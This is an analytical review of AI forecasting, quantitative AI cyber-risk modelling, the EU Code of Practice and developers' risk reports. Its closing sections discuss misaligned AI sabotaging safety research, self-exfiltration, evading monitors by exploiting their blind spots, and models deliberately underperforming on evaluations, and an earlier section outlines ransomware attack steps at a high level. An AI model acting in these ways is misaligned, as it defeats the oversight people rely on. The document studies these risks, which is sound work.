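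A model can be the least bad one available and still not be good enough to act on. By August 2026 the team had conceded much of the case against the time-horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew what horizon full automation of coding required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because disagreement about the curve could lead to vastly different dates. They added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on companies' revenue.

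The forecasters also disagreed with one another. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The shared framework made this gap visible, but a reader who learned the dates from the story would not have seen it.

### How the predictions have fared

The team graded its own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The last row below comes from Todd.

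| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annual revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

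The team found that its numerical measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 per cent, because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the team had published, which contained an error. People who judged the forecast by that graph would have thought progress was slower than the model implied.

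The team judged that most of the story's descriptions also held up, though some were easy to get right, such as the account of how companies train models. In April 2026 the outside scorecard *AI 2027 Tracker* listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. Todd compared many forecasts in October and put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's. The story ranked among the most accurate forecasts in that comparison, and the superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

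Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, judges AI 2027 much more harshly, based on work inside AI companies instead of benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths in AI 2027 were 111 times those OpenAI had measured internally and 114 times Google's. A forecast that is close on test scores and revenue can evidently still be far off on the everyday research that its later chapters depend on.

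The team moved its own dates later and then earlier again. The milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher is AI that the company would rather keep than the best human researchers.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median is mid-2028 |
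| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change partly to faster growth in METR's measurements and partly to a new judgement by Kokotajlo. Impressed by a recent model, he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

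The November change followed a METR report on the developer Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The story was closer, with the same speed-up arriving five months later than METR's estimate implies.

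The team got new dates from the old model by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These runs gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The forecast therefore depends on the part of the model that its makers had thought least likely and had least reason to check. Simpler extrapolations, which also depend on METR's central estimate, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If the true acceleration was 1.3 times, AI's contribution must have been well below 1.7 times, and the result is much less surprising.

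Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the step from automating AI research to automating every other kind of work. The team also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and extending that to other work may depend on data that researchers can collect only slowly. Faster research at Anthropic gives someone who already doubted that step no reason to change their mind.

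## Quantitative risk models for AI, 2025–2026

Even with an accurate forecast of when AI will reach some ability, a regulator would not know how much harm to expect from it. Developers' safety policies mostly don't estimate this harm either. They specify an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and require safeguards once tests show that a model has it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that an ability is only a source of risk. A developer who never estimates the harm cannot work out how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the reduction is enough.

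The team works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its announcement of the project, cites the Reactor Safety Study as a precedent because that study drew attention to the small failures behind Three Mile Island, even though critics disputed its numbers. The team started with cyberattacks because criminals already use AI for them and analysts can measure most of the harm in dollars.

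### From test scores to annual losses

The method has six steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used it to build models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors, much as FAIR does:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios. With advice from four security experts, they cut these to nine, favouring attacks that were realistic, already common and likely to benefit from AI. The nine range from amateurs diverting invoice payments to a leading state's best hackers stealing weapon designs. In the scenario they describe most fully, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public website. The gang copies the company's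 files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

Next, the modellers split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' actions by 14 aims, such as getting in, gaining administrator privileges or moving to other machines. They keep a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack, so they multiply the chances of success at each step to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Finer steps are easier to estimate individually. But a modeller who spells out the routes will miss some that an expert would have allowed for in a broader answer, and experts may each picture a different route.

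The third step is a baseline without AI, which they took from police reports, security companies' surveys and past cases. For the ransomware gangs it is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Some inputs required a lot of guesswork. Security companies' figures for the average ransom differed several-fold. The team multiplied one survey's average payment of $106,000 by about five, the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey, to get $550,000. Assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay, this gives $165,000 per successful attack. Without the multiplication, it would have been about $32,000. The choice has a limited effect on the estimated damage because the cost of recovery, $650,000, makes up four-fifths of the total.

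They also checked their ransom figures against an outside estimate. The figures imply that these gangs, with about 100 people in total, collect about $20 million a year. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people in the business would collect about $600 million a year worldwide, compared with one estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the ransom figures but does not test the recovery costs, which account for most of the loss.

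A security expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but one reviewer and three planted errors are too few to show how often reviewers miss smaller errors. The team also acknowledges that reviewers may stay too close to the estimates they are shown.

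In the fourth step, they linked each factor to a test of AI ability, using two of the more than 20 sets of tests they examined. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. In October 2025 the best results they used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Some of the links are weak. For example, they linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, although they doubted that either test has much to do with ransoms.

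In the fifth step, experts estimate how much AI would change each factor. For a given test task, they imagine an AI model that can solve this task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate, for example, how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to break into the company's network. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each expert followed the IDEA protocol, making 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. One scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team did this only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, it used AI-simulated experts.

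Finally, a computer combines the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves the link between one person's pessimism about getting in and the same person's pessimism about what happens next. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the average of each distribution is:

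mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an expert thinks 12 gangs most likely but would accept anything from 4 to 58, the simulation's mean is about 18. That is about 50% higher than the expert's best guess because the range extends much further above 12 than below it.

### What the cyberattack models showed

The table gives the AI-simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small companies. Each cell has the most likely value, followed by the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of the simulation's results.

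| Factor | With the AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves all the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running malicious code | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining higher privileges | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Moving to other machines | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypting the files | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28–1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38–1.53m) |
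| Number of gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |

The differences between the columns are small compared with the ranges. The most likely number of gangs rises by half, but in each column the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom. The baseline without AI had ten gangs, a 65 per cent chance of moving to other machines and an 80 per cent chance of encrypting the files. These values are all well within the ranges in both columns.

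The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase came in the scenario where amateurs send fraudulent emails. More capable AI raised the expected loss further. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer them mainly for others to criticise.

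In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the expected loss. The simulated experts explained that today's AI tools could mislead and slow skilled attackers. But the team also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean. If the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $15 million, its mean is $4 million. An estimator who thinks AI will raise the most likely damage to $3 million, with a range from $2 million to $4 million, gives a mean of $3 million. The expected loss falls by a quarter even though the estimator thinks AI makes a typical attack worse.

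The models may be more useful for finding the steps where attackers fail most often. The team measures a step's difficulty as the negative logarithm of its chance of success. If one step succeeds half the time and another 80 per cent of the time, the first accounts for 76 per cent of the total difficulty. If AI raises the first step's chance of success to 85 per cent, its share falls to 42 per cent and the second becomes the main obstacle. According to the human experts' estimates for ransomware, gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving to other machines for gangs without AI, but the order reversed for gangs with the AI of late 2025. A company could use this to decide what to protect first, although the ranges in the table are so wide that the order is uncertain.

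### When one skill decides every step

These models multiply the probabilities of an attack's steps, and the result is sensitive to how the steps are related. For example, AI might raise the chance of success at each of five steps from 0.5 to 0.6. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.5⁵ to 0.6⁵, a factor of about 2.5. But if a single skill decides all five, so that a gang able to do one can do the rest, the whole attack is as likely to succeed as any one step, and its chance rises by a factor of only 1.2.

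| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Multiplied by | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 | 47 |
| One skill decides all five | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 100 |

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overstate the factor by which AI multiplies the danger, but understate both the total number of successful attacks and the number that AI adds. This matters because a regulator might limit either the proportional increase or the extra harm.

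Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts for each step's chance of success *given* that the attackers have completed the step before. In the single-skill case, a careful expert would answer 0.5 for the first step and 1 for the other four, and the product would be correct. Tying the steps to the same tests also captures some of what they have in common. But experts have to remember the condition through dozens of answers, and much of the baseline data, such as how many companies encrypt their files, covers companies in general rather than those whose other defences have already failed.

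The models do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers. If AI doubles the success rate and the higher profits then attract twice as many gangs, the loss quadruples, but the model predicts that it will double. Heavy losses may also lead companies to spend more on security. A commenter on SaferAI's announcement thought such effects could each change the answer massively and that the method left them out so that others could follow the process. The team agreed that they matter, but replied that modelling them would require experts to estimate still more numbers, perhaps badly.

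The number of possible links between factors grows quickly, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten, as the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues points out. Most current models assume that factors are independent, although abilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Touzet and colleagues, who include most of the team that built the cyberattack models, had themselves criticised published estimates of AI risk for overlooking such dependencies.

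All nine risk models depend on test scores, so a shared error could affect them all. Evaluators may fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, either because they try too little or because the model deliberately underperforms. All the risk estimates would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other single input once analysts include it.

### Asking about the parts or the whole

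The same commenter questioned whether the steps were worth estimating, and suggested describing a new AI model to security experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. The commenter expected this to give a more accurate total, because experts would allow for defenders' reactions and other effects the formula omits.

SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier and had agreed on the answers more readily. The commenter considered this agreement a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, the commenter argued, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the parts, and the model does not show that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks, in which case their disagreement is partly a misunderstanding. But it had no counterargument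 to the possibility that averaging over different imagined attacks is an advantage, as it can be in crowd forecasting.

Earlier research only partly supports SaferAI's approach. MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting an estimate into parts helps when the quantity is extreme and uncertain, as annual losses from AI-assisted crime certainly are. However, it helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole, and some of the experts told SaferAI that the test task they had to consider had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI hopes to ask experts to estimate both the parts and the whole and then compare the answers, but so far it has lacked the time and money. The comparison would be a rare direct test of a structured model against unaided judgement.

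A model lets readers see which factor contributes most and which number they dispute, even if its total is no more accurate. The commenter accepted that having experts explain their forecasts, if necessary with small models of their own, had large benefits, but wanted the explanations and models to inform the final judgement rather than determine it.

### Networks, bands and costs

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start from the regulator's decision instead of a particular attack, and ask whether the danger from AI has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in releasing a model. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events change the probability of others. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply values along a chain of steps. This paper's network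 also includes defences and other shared influences.

A small invented network shows the difference. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new AI model can find unknown software flaws. If it can, each of two steps in an attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and if it can't, each succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The model then passes a test that 90 per cent of capable models pass, along with 20 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises to:

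(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

After the test, the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 22 per cent to about 44 per cent (0.66 × 0.8² + 0.34 × 0.2²). An analyst who multiplied the average chance for each step, about 60 per cent, as if the two steps were independent would get 35 per cent. With a threshold of 40 per cent, only the network's estimate would trigger a response.

This flexibility requires many more numbers. An event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and an event that depends on ten needs 1,024. Arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

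Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues tried to avoid exact probabilities in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (April 2025). They worry more about missing a danger than about misjudging its size. In their method, assessors work through a list of what an AI system can do, knows, has access to and could affect, rather than picking likely attacks. They trace how each item could lead to harm, and then work backwards from the harms. They consider incompetence as well as skill, since a system can do damage by being bad at a task people trust it with. Murray and colleagues call the method systematic but potentially overwhelming, because it produces so many scenarios.

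Wisakanto and colleagues place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood and a band of severity, which together give one of ten levels of risk. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the chance that an ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. When little is known, broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure, but multiplying the chances increases that uncertainty. If assessors know each chance only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. Assessors can use a band that wide to identify the scenarios that deserve attention, but it could easily include values on both sides of a legal limit. Cox showed that grids of likelihood and severity can also rank risks in the wrong order.

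Analysts can also estimate costs instead of probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work SaferAI drew on for its list of attack methods, used records of more than 12,000 incidents to identify steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources. They then asked how much cheaper AI makes those steps. If a gang spends $100,000 on an attack, including $40,000 on finding a flaw, and AI cuts the cost of finding the flaw by three-quarters, the attack now costs $70,000. Murray and colleagues accept that cost may be a simpler measure of what AI adds, but prefer probabilities because time, money and knowledge are difficult to convert into one cost. Analysts also cannot tell from the cost alone how many more attacks will follow.

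### What experts expect if AI improves

Some researchers combine a shorter model with a direct question about the outcome. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti study how AI could help attackers create a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and did far more damage than ordinary ransomware does. They conclude that the main obstacle is finding an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without its user doing anything. In their pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters, the median estimated chance of a worm attack costing more than $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled if AI that could find such exploits were widely available. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold.

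These answers are conditional, which makes them easier to use than a plain forecast. People who disagree about when AI will be able to find such exploits can still agree on what would follow, and testers can check whether the condition has been met.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same type of question about biology in 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched such teams in a test in spring 2025.

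The mistake about timing greatly affects the total. Someone who accepted both estimates and gave the AI result a 10 per cent chance would have put the overall risk at 0.42 per cent a year. Once the result was in, their estimate should have risen to 1.5 per cent, more than three times as high. But the experts might not all stand by the higher figure. A conditional forecast protects against errors about when a result will come, but it can still be wrong about what the result would mean. Experts who thought the test very hard for AI may also have assumed that any AI able to pass it would be good at much else. After seeing a real model pass, they could reasonably decide that the test means less than they had supposed.

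SaferAI's nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their estimates of quantities also varied more as the test tasks became harder. Some estimates were still odd after the discussion round. One expert's figure for a gang with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

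The team also looked at whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts. Some evidently took little account of how many of their colleagues disagreed. These correlations don't measure accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong.

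### AI-simulated experts

Estimating about ten factors in each of nine models, at five levels of ability, would take human experts years of part-time work, so SaferAI gave the job to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. SaferAI described five imaginary security experts, such as a professional tester who breaks into large companies' networks, and had Claude answer as each one. Claude first worked out what a test task required, then gave a range, looked for signs of overconfidence, and gave a final estimate with reasons.

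In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' expected increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. Since the other eight scenarios use only simulated experts, Murray and colleagues warn that the totals for those scenarios may be systematically too low.

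The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. All five were the same AI model playing different roles, so their agreement may not reflect consensus, and averaging their estimates will not cancel errors that come from the same training data. A second round of estimates, which often improves human panels' answers, made no significant difference.

For some factors, the simulated experts thought AI would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, even though the instructions stated that it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty. The simulated experts may have paid too much attention to how closely each task resembled the step in question. They may instead have judged the tasks' difficulty better than the team did in its ranking, and the human experts' answers may have risen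 smoothly only because those experts saw all the tasks side by side.

In earlier checks, the simulated experts' estimates changed sensibly when the team described a more skilled attacker or a better-defended company. When the team described the same real AI models by their scores on Cybench and then on BountyBench, the two sets of estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows consistency, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The simulated experts also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, but the two groups differed from each other, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

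Other researchers have had mixed results. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues cites work in which simulated experts' risk estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers. It also cites a study by Selby and colleagues, who found that AI models can supply useful starting probabilities for statistical models, but favour subjects well represented in their training data and give different answers from one another.

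The workshop paper raises the deeper objection that the method is circular, because the AI that estimates the danger is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. If AI models misjudge some of their own abilities, an AI-simulated panel will probably make the same mistake. A more capable model might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and distort its answers. The objection applies less to questions about human criminals, such as how often small companies pay ransoms, than to questions about how useful AI will be to criminals, which SaferAI mainly asks. There is no easy alternative, because few people know both AI and computer crime well. The workshop paper recommends keeping human experts involved and testing the simulated ones on questions with known answers.

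### No outcomes to check against

Jackson and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, computer security, risk modelling and governance. Its authors include people who built the SaferAI models, the Bayesian network for thresholds and Wisakanto's framework, so they are largely describing weaknesses in their own work.

The most serious problem with quantitative models of AI risk is that nobody can compare them with outcomes. The catastrophes they describe have not happened, and nobody has kept good records of near misses. Even for ordinary cybercrime, reports of damage vary widely between sources and rarely show whether the attackers used AI. The comparison will become harder as more criminals use AI, because there will soon be few attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

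Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI model and compare their success at a hacking task with that of novices without access. SaferAI wants to publish its predictions before the results of such studies come out. It also predicts that each ransomware gang will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see that increase. A failed prediction would be hard to interpret, though, because the risk models assume that companies' defences stay the same. If attacks did not increase, the estimates for attackers might be wrong or the defences might have improved.

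An analyst can also vary the inputs to see how the result changes. If doubling one number hardly changes the total, an error in that number matters little. If small changes reverse the conclusion, the conclusion is unreliable. These checks show how sensitive a result is to its inputs, but they don't show whether it is correct.

Many of the workshop's participants thought current models may give only a lower bound on risk. The nine scenarios cover a fraction of what attackers could do, and SaferAI chose them partly because such attacks were already common. The standard formula for combining alternative routes includes a term for unlisted routes, much like the "other" category Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of accidents. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity.

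Rare, very large losses probably also lead experts to underestimate risk. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $0.8 million, but one spreads to thousands of other companies and costs $800 million, the average is about $8.8 million. An expert who considers only ordinary attacks will miss nine-tenths of that. SaferAI recommends modelling such extremes separately. A lower bound is enough to show that a danger is unacceptable and may help compare safeguards, but it cannot show that an AI model is safe.

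Some simplifications could make the estimates too high. The cyberattack models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, although some developers' safeguards may stop some attackers, and they leave out whatever defenders gain from AI. The totals are therefore more safely called a lower bound because they omit some scenarios than because the estimate for each scenario is too low.

Several participants doubted that the evidence could support more detailed models. Each extra step or link needs another estimate, and where data are poor, Jackson and colleagues warn, the detail can give "a false sense of accuracy" while making the result depend more on weak assumptions. They see a stronger case for using several simple models with different structures. Weather forecasters already combine models this way, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and their combined forecasts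 are better calibrated.

If one model estimates the annual loss from an attack at $100 million and another at $1 billion, a regulator cannot tell whether the loss exceeds a $500 million limit. But both models may show that fixing software flaws faster would prevent 40 per cent of the loss and training staff would prevent 10 per cent. A company could then act on the ranking without knowing which total is right. If the models rank the options differently, the disagreement shows which assumption most needs research.

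Weather forecasters can decide how much weight to give each model because they find out every day which did best. AI risk modellers cannot do this because they lack such feedback. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share inputs. Two models that both rely on Cybench scores, the MITRE catalogue and the same few experts could agree closely and be wrong for the same reason.

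## The EU Code of Practice and developers' risk reports, 2025–2026

### What the Code asks for

European law already requires the developers of the most advanced AI to assess its risks, although nobody can yet check a model of those risks against outcomes. The EU's AI Act sets out the duties in general terms, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

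A developer that signs the Code writes scenarios for each risk, tests its AI model, models the risk, estimates it and then decides whether it is acceptable. Under Measure 3.3, developers use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" that build on the scenarios. Under Measure 3.4, they "will estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the Commission gives three examples.

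| Format | Example in the Code |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" |

A developer can therefore satisfy Measure 3.4 with one word. Two of the three examples are risk matrices, the format that Cox criticised.

A strict regulator might still argue that "moderate" alone was no longer enough once researchers had built working quantitative models. Measure 3.4 also calls for state-of-the-art estimation methods, and a recital suggests that developers will often need the state of the art unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with something simpler. The developer could reply that the Code itself lists "moderate" as an example, and that SaferAI advises against using its own figures for decisions. On the present wording, the developer has the better argument.

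Whether a risk is judged acceptable depends mainly on what the AI can do. Developers must normally define measurable tiers of ability, and may add risk estimates if they wish. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If past estimates had proved five times too low, a developer with a numerical estimate could multiply it by five, as Benjamin and colleagues proposed for rockets. A developer that rates a risk "moderate" has no number to adjust, so it has to build in the margin another way, perhaps by adding safeguards one tier early. In either case, AI developers have almost no record of past accuracy to draw on.

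The Code is voluntary. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Act's duties for developers have applied to new AI models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information or order a recall were due to start only on 2 August 2026, so as of December 2026 those powers are at most four months old. Developers send their full justification to the EU's AI Office, but outsiders have to rely largely on what the companies publish, much of it under the companies' own safety policies.

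### Ability thresholds at OpenAI

Under its April 2025 policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests whether an AI model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous ability. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

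The final step is expert narrative, even if the test scores are precise, because the staff have to judge what "sufficiently" means. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company responded with extra monitoring, which adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. There is no estimate of how much harm the monitoring prevents, so nobody can say whether 20 per cent is too much or too little.

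OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the European rules and a similar Californian law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework counts a risk as systemic if one incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood. A 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 60 deaths both meet the severity threshold, and only the word "foreseeably" could distinguish them.

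Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, called it a weaker alternative with no binding rules on how the company uses its AI internally. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

### Anthropic's risk model in words

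Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than a threshold would require. It began with a trial run in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from its AI acting against people's wishes to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers AI models up to 15 July.

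Its longest argument concerns misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as an AI sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for later AI models to use, or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides misalignment into three kinds and considers how likely each is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards are to fail.

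| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

The expected harm from each kind is the product of the entries in its row. This is a structured risk model that uses words instead of numbers, so a reader can see which judgement supports which conclusion but cannot do the multiplication. If "very low" could mean anything from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and "somewhat low" anything from 10 to 40 per cent, the chance of severe, pervasive misalignment getting past the safeguards is between 0.01 and 2 per cent, a 200-fold range. Anthropic's staff may have had a narrower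 range in mind, but the words do not convey it.

The structure does reveal a dependency that looser prose could have hidden. Anthropic argues that safeguards should work partly because a misaligned AI would probably make several harmful attempts, and monitors would see many of them and catch at least one. If monitors catch 80 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, five attempts will all escape about three times in 10,000. But if the AI knows what the monitors miss, all five can escape for the same reason. In the worst case, this happens 20 per cent of the time, or about 600 times as often.

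Anthropic first claims that its AI models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Several later claims rely on this one, because Anthropic treats the lack of evidence of severe misalignment as a sign that there is none. If the first claim is wrong, those later claims can fail too.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Readers cannot tell from these ratings whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Anthropic also raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons, after finding that a filter meant to block dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The earlier rating had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing, the same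 problem the builders of Browns Ferry created when they broke the rules on separating cables. A numerical model would also have contained the error, but readers could have corrected it and recalculated the result.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the argument about undetected misaligned reasoning. Anthropic's next report, from February 2026, rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating.

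Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave a more mixed verdict on the misalignment argument of August 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the AI models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

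How long a low risk rating lasts depends on why the risk was rated low. In an invented example, Anthropic and METR both put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, based on estimates for three conditions that must all hold for it to happen.

| | AI tries to cause harm | AI is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Result | Result if capability rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training and safeguards | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
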